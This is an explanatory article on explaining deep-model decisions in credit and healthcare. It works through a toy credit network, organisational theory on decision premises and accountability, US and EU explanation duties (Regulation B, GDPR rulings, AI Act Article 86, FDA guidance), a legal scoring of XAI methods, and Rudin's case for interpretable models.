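# Explaining the decisions of deep models in finance and healthcare: methods, tests and accountability

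## What a deep decision model is and why people ask it for reasons

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms people can use, why a model produced a particular output. Explanations are most needed when the output affects someone's life, such as when a bank scores a loan application or a hospital system flags a scan as suspicious. Many of these institutions now use deep models, which are neural networks that compute their output through several layers of intermediate values. Developers give the network past cases with known outcomes instead of writing rules for it, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match those outcomes closely enough.

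Older decision software had reasons built in. MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules that contributed to a diagnosis because people had written each rule as a statement about patients and bacteria. A trained network contains no such statements, so someone has to construct any reasons given for its decisions.

People want a model's decisions explained for different purposes. An applicant turned down by a bank may want to know what to change, or whether the bank made a mistake. A radiologist wants to know whether to believe the model when it flags a scan. A developer wants to know whether the network has learned to rely on something irrelevant, like the image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag that appeared on horse photographs. In some cases the law requires a lender to give reasons even if the applicant does not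 ask.

### How a network turns inputs into a score

A very small, invented credit model is enough to show the mechanics. It takes three inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1: credit utilisation *u* (how much of the available credit the applicant is using), missed payments *m*, and income *i*. Two intermediate values, called hidden units, sit between the inputs and the score:

h1 = max(0, u + m − 1)

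h2 = max(0, u − i)

risk = 0.1 + 0.6·h1 + 0.4·h2

Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by weights (here 1, −1 or 0), adds a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This cut-off at zero allows an input to matter a great deal for one applicant and not at all for another. Without it, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs, however many layers it had.

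The applicant in this example uses most of the available credit (u = 0.9), has a poor payment record (m = 0.8) and has a fairly low income (i = 0.4).

| Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 | 0.7 |
| h2 | 0.9 − 0.4 | 0.5 |
| risk | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.72 |

This network has only one layer of hidden units, so strictly speaking it is not deep. A working model stacks many layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and each layer may hold hundreds or thousands of units. The arithmetic inside each unit is much the same.

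### From a score to a decision

The network gives the applicant a risk score of 0.72, and the lender refuses credit at 0.5 or above. That threshold is not part of the network. Somebody at the lender chose it, presumably by weighing the cost of bad loans against the cost of turning away customers who would have paid. Had they chosen 0.75, the applicant would have received the loan with the same score. "Why did you refuse me?" therefore covers at least two questions: why the score was 0.72, and why the lender set the threshold at 0.5.

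A person may also review the score before the decision is made. Some lenders apply the threshold automatically, while others send the score to a loan officer who can overrule it. In a hospital, the score typically goes to a clinician, who considers it along with the patient's history and an examination.

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel memorial prize in economics for his work on how organisations decide, thought that almost no decision in an organisation is the work of one individual. *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) cites his view that even where one person has final responsibility, the components of the decision can be traced through formal and informal channels to many others. In the loan case, those others include the analysts who picked the training data, whoever defined what counts as a default, and the committee that set the threshold. An explanation of the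 network's arithmetic leaves out most of these people.

### Why this network can be read and a large one cannot

The example network has eleven adjustable numbers, three of them zero, and it translates into English without much loss. The unit h1 is positive only when utilisation and missed payments add up to more than 1, so it picks out heavy borrowing combined with a bad payment record. The unit h2 is positive only when utilisation exceeds income on the 0-to-1 scales, which is roughly borrowing out of proportion to means. Each unit is either on or off, which gives four cases to consider. For the applicant both are on, and the whole network reduces to

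risk = u + 0.6m − 0.4i − 0.5.

Anyone can now check claims about it by hand. For example, no increase in income alone would have got this applicant the loan. Raising income lowers the risk only until income reaches 0.9, when h2 drops to zero and the risk levels off at 0.52.

This becomes impractical as a model grows, because the number of possible on/off combinations doubles with every unit added. Thirty units allow up to about a billion. Not all of these can occur, but far too many do for anyone to go through them one at a time.

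The other problem, probably the more serious, is that the units stop meaning anything. h2 was easy to put into words because it subtracts one familiar quantity from another. A unit in the tenth layer of an image network computes a weighted sum of hundreds of other units, which are themselves sums of other units, and so on down to the brightness values of single pixels. We have no reason to expect the result to match anything a doctor has a word for.

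The score is hard to explain even though nothing about the model is secret. The bank can print out every weight, and a computer can reproduce the score exactly, but nobody could use a full record of several million multiplications as an explanation, however accurate it was. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described organisations as machinery for coping with the limits on what people can comprehend and compute. A deep model eases the limit on computing but not the limit on comprehension, which it may make worse because the organisation now relies on a step that none of its members can follow.

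### Kinds of explanation

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares the definitions of explanation used across software engineering and proposes a common one, in which an explanation is information that helps a certain kind of recipient understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. Its running example is a smart coffee machine, whose owner and repair technician need different explanations. Similarly, in the loan example, the reduced formula above is a good explanation for a colleague checking the model but probably no explanation at all for the applicant.

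Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model's own structure serves as the explanation, as it does for the little credit network. A post-hoc explanation is computed by a separate method after the model has produced its output. Such a method might vary the inputs and record how the score changes, or fit a simpler model to the complicated one's outputs. The result is often an attribution, a number for each input that represents how much it contributed to one particular score. Because many post-hoc methods don't examine the network's internals, they work on models that nobody can read, but their results need checking.

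Explanations also differ in scope. Some cover one case ("this applicant's risk is 0.72 because both units are on") and others cover a whole model ("missed payments raise the risk only when utilisation and missed payments add up to more than 1"). Inferring one from the other is risky. An extra 0.1 of missed payments adds 0.06 to the risk near the applicant's position, but adds nothing for a customer with utilisation of 0.5 and missed payments of 0.3. An applicant mostly needs an explanation of their own case, whereas an auditor looking for unfair treatment across thousands of customers needs an explanation of the whole model.

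Confusing faithful explanations with plausible ones causes the most trouble. A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output, while a plausible one only has to seem right to the person reading it. Suppose the customer just mentioned has an income of 0.2. Then h1 is 0, h2 is 0.3, and the risk is 0.22, so the lender approves the loan. Suppose also that someone writes in the file that missed payments pushed this customer's score up. Any loan officer would find this explanation plausible, because missed payments usually are a sign of risk. But it is false, because the score would still have been 0.22 with no missed payments.

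In the small network, a few seconds of arithmetic expose the error. Nobody can do the arithmetic for a deep model in their head, so readers fall back on asking whether the explanation sounds sensible, which means checking it against what they already believed. That check fails when the model has gone wrong. For the horse classifier, an explanation that pointed to the mane and legs would have seemed plausible, but the faithful explanation pointed to a copyright tag and would have looked absurd. Leue and colleagues end by proposing that the definition of an explanation include correctness. This addition seems necessary, because the false note in the file would count as an explanation under a definition based only on the recipient's sense of having understood.

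### When an explanation becomes a premise

An explanation can be faithful and still make no difference to anyone. Simon's idea of a decision premise helps to explain what making a difference would involve. A decision premise is a fact or value from which a person or organisation draws a decision. Spender (2024) recounts in *Simon and Knight* that Simon held that reasoning can start only once it has premises, and that he took the premise rather than the decision as the basic unit of analysis. On this view, we understand what an organisation does by asking which premises reach which people.

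Simon traced the idea to a puzzle he met in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims but kept quarrelling over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. Simon concluded that they were starting from different ideas of what a playground was. One pictured a green space in a crowded city and the other a place where children play with adult guidance, so better arithmetic would not have settled the argument.

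Premises are either factual or value premises. Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, a set of lecture notes on Simon's book *Administrative Behavior*, gives the book's example of a park foreman. The foreman's factual premises are budgets, work methods and unit costs, and the value premises are standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreational use. Simon counted any claim about how things are as factual, however conjectural. By that standard, the score of 0.72 is a factual premise even though it is a forecast, while the threshold of 0.5 reflects a value premise about which mistakes the lender would rather make. Simon (1997), in *Administrative Behavior*, warned that problems do not reach an administrator with facts and values already separated. The score mixes them too, because someone had to decide whether a payment thirty days late counts as a default before training the network.

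A premise is also looser than a rule. Levinthal and Newark (2023), in *Putting the individual in the context of the organization*, describe premises as a framework that shapes people's choices but leaves them discretion. Their examples are broad commitments, such as Patagonia's emphasis on sustainability. They contrast premises with "if this, then that" standard operating procedures, though they think these too leave some discretion. An automatic refusal at 0.5 is an almost pure "if–then" procedure, whereas the same score shown on a clinician's screen beside the patient's notes is a premise.

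The economist Oliver Williamson objected that nobody had built a workable theory of organisational forms on decision premises. His own approach, which explains those forms by the costs of making and policing transactions, had already produced many results. Loasby, in *Decision Premises, Institutions and Organisation*, replies that economists neglect premises because they assume that everyone already has the right ones. People facing real uncertainty cannot find the right premises just by observing the world. They have to impose some and hope these are adequate, so they can go wrong even when their logic is flawless. Williamson may well be right about theories of the firm, but Loasby's point matters more for judging explanations, because a loan officer who reasons flawlessly from an unfaithful explanation can still reach a bad decision.

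Simon was writing about memoranda and manuals rather than attributions, but his account suggests three conditions that must hold before an explanation can serve as a premise.

An explanation has to reach the person who decides. Simon made the same point about decisions taken high in a hierarchy, which have no effect on the staff below unless someone communicates them. If the data science team produces attributions for every loan application but files them on a server that loan officers never open, the attributions are not premises of any loan decision. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* criticises Simon for assuming that such communication mostly works, and lists incomplete communication between divisions among the ordinary failings of organisations. That criticism looks fair, and it is a reason to check whether explanations reach the people who decide.

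The officer making the decision also has to understand the explanation. Simon argues that people choose using a drastically simplified picture of the situation, which includes only the few factors they think most relevant. A list of four attributions might fit into that picture if the officer knows what each number is measured against, but a list of two hundred will not.

Finally, the explanation has to be able to change the conclusion. If an officer has no power to overrule the threshold, the refusal goes out however well the officer understands the explanation. A good explanation will often confirm a good decision, so it doesn't have to change the outcome every time. But if no explanation could have led to a different outcome, then the explanation played no part in that decision. It may still be a premise of another one. The refused applicant can use it to decide whether to pay down a credit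 card or to complain, and a developer can use it to decide whether to retrain the model.

Simon, in a passage quoted by Simonsen, defined authority as a relationship in which a subordinate lets another person's decision guide their own choices without weighing its merits. A risk score can acquire authority in this sense when busy staff stop questioning it. One hope for explanations is that they will lead staff to question the score again by giving them something to disagree with. But explanations might equally add to the score's authority, since a score with reasons looks more carefully considered than one without. Which effect explanations have needs to be tested empirically.

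### What accountability requires beyond an explanation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which people often call a model accountable once it comes with explanations. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition applies fairly easily to a bank or a hospital, where the forum might be a court, a financial supervisor or a professional association.

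The lender is responsible for the loan decision, because the network cannot owe anyone an explanation or suffer for giving a bad one. The lender's conduct therefore needs explaining, including how it chose what the network should predict, set the threshold and decided whether officers may overrule it. An explanation of how the score reached 0.72 covers only a small part of that conduct and does not justify it. For instance, utilisation enters both hidden units of the example network, so it can count twice against a heavy borrower. An attribution would correctly show that utilisation counted for a lot, but the lender would still have to decide whether it should count twice.

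A letter listing four reasons is also a one-way message, which Bovens does not count as accountability. Somebody must be able to ask why the cutoff is 0.5, or what the lender did when the model's errors came to light, and somebody at the lender has to answer. Publishing more information does not fix this. Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability but not as sufficient, because openness can supply a forum with information but does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it.

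Scholars disagree over whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes it because he thinks it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He prefers the softer word "consequences", however, so as not to exclude bodies such as ombudsmen, which often cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. For a lender, the consequences might be a reversed decision, a fine, or an order to withdraw the model.

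The two roles also differ in timing. Accountability in this sense means that the actor answers to the forum after the fact. An explanation on a clinician's screen before a diagnosis is part of the basis for the diagnosis, and it becomes part of an account only if someone later asks why the clinician followed or ignored the model. The clinician may have half a minute and needs the two or three factors that bear on this patient. A court may have months and will want to know how the hospital tested the model, who approved it, and what staff were told to do when they disagreed with it.

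## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The United States and the European Union require explanations through separate laws on credit, data protection, AI and medical devices, but neither gives people a general right to have a model's output explained. The duties under these laws differ in who has to explain, who receives the explanation and what it has to contain. The oldest duty, which predates deep models in lending by decades, applies to almost any refusal of credit, whether a neural network, a simple scorecard or a loan officer made the decision.

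### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Congress added a duty to give reasons in 1976, partly to make discrimination harder and partly to help refused applicants learn where they fell short or spot a mistake. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now maintains.

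Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. If the notice leaves out the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them and the lender has 30 days to answer. The duty also covers adverse changes to existing accounts. Businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they request them in writing.

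The lender's reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. In the earlier example, the lender therefore could not lawfully send a letter that gave only the applicant's risk score of 0.72 and the cutoff of 0.5. A letter listing credit utilisation and missed payments would probably comply.

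That letter can be very short. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons behind a score. Identifying those reasons is hard when the score comes from a deep model.

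The commentary is much stricter about accuracy, and requires an explanation to be faithful, not just plausible. The stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the notice must list it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

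When a model and a loan officer both take part in a decision, the reasons for refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors in the model. If the applicant passed the model and an officer then refused the application, the reasons must be what the officer relied on, even if the model had used the same facts. If the score fell in a grey band and an officer then refused the application, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that runs an attribution method on every refused application and prints the top four results would give the wrong reasons to applicants who passed the model but were refused by an officer.

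Lenders also have to keep this duty separate from those under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law requires a lender to disclose that it relied on information from outside its own files and the application. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used, along with up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries). Those factors explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's model, so copying them into the notice does not satisfy Regulation B. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) uses rental history to show that a refused borrower's rights can depend on how the lender obtained the data.

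None of this requires the lender to justify the cutoff, disclose how much weight each factor had, or tell the applicant what would have changed the result.

### Why the duty outlived the CFPB's guidance on algorithms

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm for credit decisions if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for them. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against ticking the closest box on a sample form when that box did not match the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars among the dozens of documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025.

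Withdrawing the circulars did not remove the duty to give reasons, because they had only interpreted it. The Federal Reserve Board (2011), which was responsible for Regulation B before the CFPB, traced that duty to section 701(d) of the Act, which only Congress can repeal. The regulation and its commentary still require the reasons to be specific and accurate, with no exception for models that are hard to understand. A lender that does not know which factors drove a refusal cannot describe them accurately, so the circular's conclusion still seems to follow from the remaining text.

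The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes: the rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. It lists no change to the duty to give reasons, but removing the effects test, better known as disparate impact, limits what applicants can do with the reasons they get. Even if an applicant learns that a neutral-looking factor counted against them and that it excludes one group far more often than another, the regulation no longer treats that effect as discrimination in itself.

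Lenders no longer have a clear official answer to a question many of them were asking, and applicants have lost a sign that the bureau meant to enforce it. The practical advice has changed less. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation that studies credit technology, still advises lenders that notices based on machine-learning models must specifically and accurately explain the principal reasons. Its report describes how lenders can check that an explanation technique is reliable for their model and setting.

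### What bank examiners look for

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, published a framework on 4 November 2026 for examiners who review how banks use AI. It calls AI "super intelligence", the term US agencies have used since an executive order that autumn. The OCC (2026) defines the term as the technologies that the law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. Supervisory papers can therefore use the term for an ordinary credit model whose capabilities have not changed.

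The OCC's supervisory framework gives explanation a small role and sets no standard for a good one. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's sixteen components. Explainability is one of several factors, including reversibility and the sensitivity of the data, that a bank may weigh when it rates the risk of a use. The part on compliance states that a system's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain but does not change the bank's legal obligations.

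The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no new duties. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves and says it sets no enforceable standard. The OCC also says the framework applies more to generative systems and to agents that take actions. A network that only scores loan applications falls mainly under the model risk guidance that the OCC (2026) issued on 17 April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

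Banks may still treat such documents as more than suggestions. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office found an earlier piece of model risk guidance was in fact a rule. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and monitor the systems that the April guidance leaves out.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework later in November. Its main complaint, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), was that the framework does not address the risk of AI models turning down creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group's AI director, Evan LeFlore, asked how a bank that cannot explain a refusal can call its processes credible. LeFlore's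 colleague Phillip Basil said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

The charge of inconsistency looks justified. The framework does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI, yet its governance component suggests that the board may establish one. The complaint about responsibility is partly about wording, since that component does mention accountable executives but says only that a bank "may" identify them. Regulation B already requires lenders to explain refusals, so the OCC had no need to create that duty, but it could have told examiners how to check whether banks fulfil it and did not. Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending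 models. The guarantee would add fairly little to existing law for consumers unless it required more than a list of factors, but an audit could reveal whether the listed factors are the true ones.

### Colorado's right to see the data

Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose clearly that they used AI in a decision affecting a customer, show the customer all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and offer a way to correct errors.

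Customers in Colorado will need both a full list of data and a list of principal reasons, because the two serve different purposes. An applicant can use the full list to discover that the bank had someone else's missed payments on file, even if those payments were the sixth most important factor and would not have appeared in a Regulation B notice. But the full list may be nearly useless as an explanation of the refusal, because two hundred correct entries do not show which ones mattered.

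The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). This extends the law to automated decisions about existing loans. The rules also set out when a company may decline a customer's request for human review.

### European rights and what triggers them

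European law has several overlapping rights to an explanation, which differ mainly in how automated a decision must be for the right to apply.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits such decisions, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. For years, lenders could easily avoid these rules because the credit agency could argue that it only calculated a score, and the bank could argue that a person had made the decision.

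The Court of Justice of the European Union closed most of that gap on 7 December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which had given a lender a score for an applicant whom the lender then refused. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the applicant would otherwise be left without an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the lender would not know the method. The agency therefore owes the applicant an explanation, at least where the score largely determines the lender's decision.

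On 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled on what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. Its purpose is to let people use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision, which they cannot sensibly do without understanding it. If a company claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

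The judgment also suggested that an adequate explanation might, for example, tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual. For the applicant in the small network, utilisation below 0.68, instead of 0.9, would have brought the risk under the cutoff. A US notice could list only "credit utilisation".

The new Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026, through each member state's legislation. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. The right to an explanation arises more easily than under the GDPR, because the creditworthiness assessment only has to involve automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give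 their own view and ask for a review. The lender must tell refused applicants about these options.

The EU's AI Act sets three layers of explanation duties for systems it classes as high-risk, according to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026). Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to document its design, logic and performance, mainly so that authorities can check compliance. Articles 13 and 14 also require the provider to give instructions to the organisation using the system, covering the system's limits, how to interpret its outputs and human oversight. Only Article 86 benefits the person affected, by entitling them to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that made the decision.

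Article 86 applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a system listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. For a loan, this plausibly includes whether an officer reviewed the score and what the cutoff was, neither of which a US notice has to contain. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so for ordinary consumer loans the right to an explanation may come mostly from the directive.

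The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not delay Article 86, but it would delay the rule that determines which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 has little to apply to without that rule. Anyone who wants to invoke the article will need to check the amended timetable first.

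The same loan can meet one of the three triggers but not another, depending on how the lender uses the score. The table assumes that each law is in force, and some of its entries are informed guesses, because the Court has considered only the GDPR's wording in these credit cases.

| How the lender uses the score | GDPR: "solely" automated | Consumer Credit Directive: assessment "involves" automated processing | AI Act: "on the basis of the output" |
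|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone at 0.5 or above | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An officer signs each refusal but nearly always follows the score | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| An officer weighs the score against payslips and an interview | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| The software files a score that the officer never opens | No | Arguably | No |

The second row matters most in practice. Adding a human signature to avoid the GDPR does little for a lender if the officer who signs has no time or authority to disagree, and it does nothing under the directive.

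### Software that advises clinicians

In American healthcare, the best-known legal test involving explanation decides whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient. This test therefore does not require developers to provide an explanation. They can provide one and perhaps avoid device regulation, or accept regulation and sell a model that clinicians cannot follow.

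The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. To meet the condition, a developer should describe in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits, what inputs it needs and how its underlying logic works. The description should also cover the data behind the software and the evidence that it performs well. The clinician should also see relevant facts about the particular case, such as missing or unusual inputs. Software for time-critical decisions is unlikely to qualify however well its developer documents it, because in an emergency the clinician may have no time to review anything.

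This test covers whether a clinician could check the recommendation, not whether clinicians do. The FDA does not prescribe an explanation method. A developer might satisfy much of the list with a good general description of a deep model, while the clinician still cannot tell why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient. The hardest question the test raises for deep models is probably whether reading such a description counts as reviewing the "basis" of the recommendation.

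Many medical deep models cannot qualify for the exemption because another of its conditions excludes software that analyses medical images. A network that flags suspicious scans is a device whether or not it provides a heat map of the image regions that most influenced its output.

Patients are owed much less explanation than professionals. The FDA's test concerns the professional, and no general federal rule entitles a patient to hear why a model recommended a treatment. To obtain informed consent, a doctor mainly has to explain the treatment, its risks and the alternatives. Some states require disclosure that AI took part, but that does not explain the recommendation. American patients have a firmer right to reasons when an employer's health plan denies a claim. Federal rules require the plan to give the specific reasons, and if it denies the claim on grounds of medical necessity, it must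 also explain the clinical judgement or offer to do so free of charge.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients a right to an explanation only for decisions involving the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk through the medical device legislation listed in Annex I instead, so the hospital gets instructions from the provider but the patient gets no Article 86 explanation. Annex III does cover some decisions around care, including emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare services and the pricing of health insurance. The GDPR's right still applies to "solely automated" decisions, but a diagnosis made by a doctor who examines the patient will usually fall outside that category. It is an open question whether the SCHUFA reasoning could cover a doctor who draws strongly on a model.

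### Matching explanation methods to the AI Act

An engineer cannot tell from words such as "clear and meaningful" which method to run. To address this, Sovrano and colleagues translated the AI Act's articles into technical properties and scored ten post-hoc methods against them. On their reading, an Article 86 explanation must name every factor that influenced the output and no others. It must also be stable (similar cases get similar explanations) and sparse (it lists few factors). Resistance to deliberate manipulation is partly required. The explanation must concern the individual case after the decision, which rules out methods that only describe the model as a whole.

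The authors used published research to rate each method from 1 (property not exhibited) to 5 (fully exhibited). They started with estimates from ChatGPT and changed all of them. To score an article, they divide each rating by 5 and average the ratings within three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The final score is the plain average of the three categories.

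SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, ranks first for Article 86. It has the top rating on both faithfulness properties, 4 on both robustness properties and 3 on sparsity, so its score is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8.

| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | a contribution for each input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
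| Anchors | a short if–then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | a simple model fitted around one case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anchors ranks second despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, which the authors treat as mandatory, because its very short rules raise its average. A court is unlikely to reason this way, since brevity does not make an explanation acceptable if it changes from one run to the next. The order below first place is also fragile, since raising DiCE's stability rating from 1 to 2 would lift its score to 0.71, ahead of Anchors. The authors found that the ranking held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings in that check.

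SHAP's lead is larger, but that lead assumes exact calculation, and the authors warn that faster approximations can be less faithful. They say the scores are relative to the ten methods and do not prove compliance. They have not yet tested the framework in a real deployment.

The study recommends that lawyers and engineers agree on a minimum for each property, but neither the study nor the Act gives figures. The study also does not cover how to present an explanation to the person receiving it, although an explanation that the person cannot follow could not reasonably be called "clear". All ten methods describe how a model behaves, but Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure, which the lender has to provide from its own records.

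## Choosing between an interpretable model and a deep model explained afterwards

Sovrano and colleagues scored methods for explaining models that people cannot interpret directly. A lender or hospital can avoid needing these methods by building an interpretable model instead. Whether that is better depends on how much accuracy the interpretable model loses and how far people can rely on a separate explanation of a deep model.

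### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She notes that a black box is usually explained with a second, simpler model that imitates it. The imitation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, people could use it instead. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and someone reading a single explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

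An imitation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, saw that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a fitted model can use race as a stand-in for them even if COMPAS doesn't use race at all.

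Some explanations are exactly true, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong if it covers every kind. For example, the applicant in the first section would have got the loan with utilisation below 0.68, and a lender could check a similar statement about a model of any size by running the model again. Rudin's objection to such counterfactuals is that they do not help a judge or loan officer combine the score with facts the model lacks. The original argument still holds against any explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, and later proofs about particular post-hoc methods support it.

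Rudin also claims that accurate interpretable models often exist. For a finite dataset, many models usually come close to the best accuracy, and Rudin calls this group the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as an argument from plausibility, but some evidence supports it. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches on that data. In an earlier project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it exposed errors in the data.

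### The argument for using a deep model anyway

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to structured data, where each input, such as income or age, already means something. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains on images, where the inputs are pixels, which mean little individually. Text and raw bank transactions are like images in this respect.

Lenders usually reduce a customer's transactions to summary figures, such as average monthly spending, before fitting a model. The bank Nubank instead trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on the transactions themselves. In *Your Spending Needs Attention*, Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) describe turning each transaction into short codes for the payment's direction, size and date, and for the words in its description. They trained the full model, which combines the transactions with 291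 conventional inputs, on 203 million rows and tested it on 2 million more.

Nubank's new transformer improved AUC by 1.25% relative to the bank's existing model. AUC, the usual measure of how well a score ranks people, is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen customer who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The existing model used boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before. Boosted trees are not deep models, but they are about as hard to interpret. Nubank now uses the transformer for every customer in one market, more than 100 million people. In a smaller experiment, the conventional summary figures alone did better than the raw transaction sequences alone, so the sequences supplemented the figures rather than replacing them.

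The fintech company Revolut has built a similar model. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results from a simple linear model that takes the network's internal values as its inputs. The system is still not interpretable, because the linear model's weights apply to values that have no names. The gains also vary by task. *CADENCE* (2026) notes that PRAGMA improved only modestly on predicting whether a subscription payment would recur, and that making the network a hundred times larger hardly helped.

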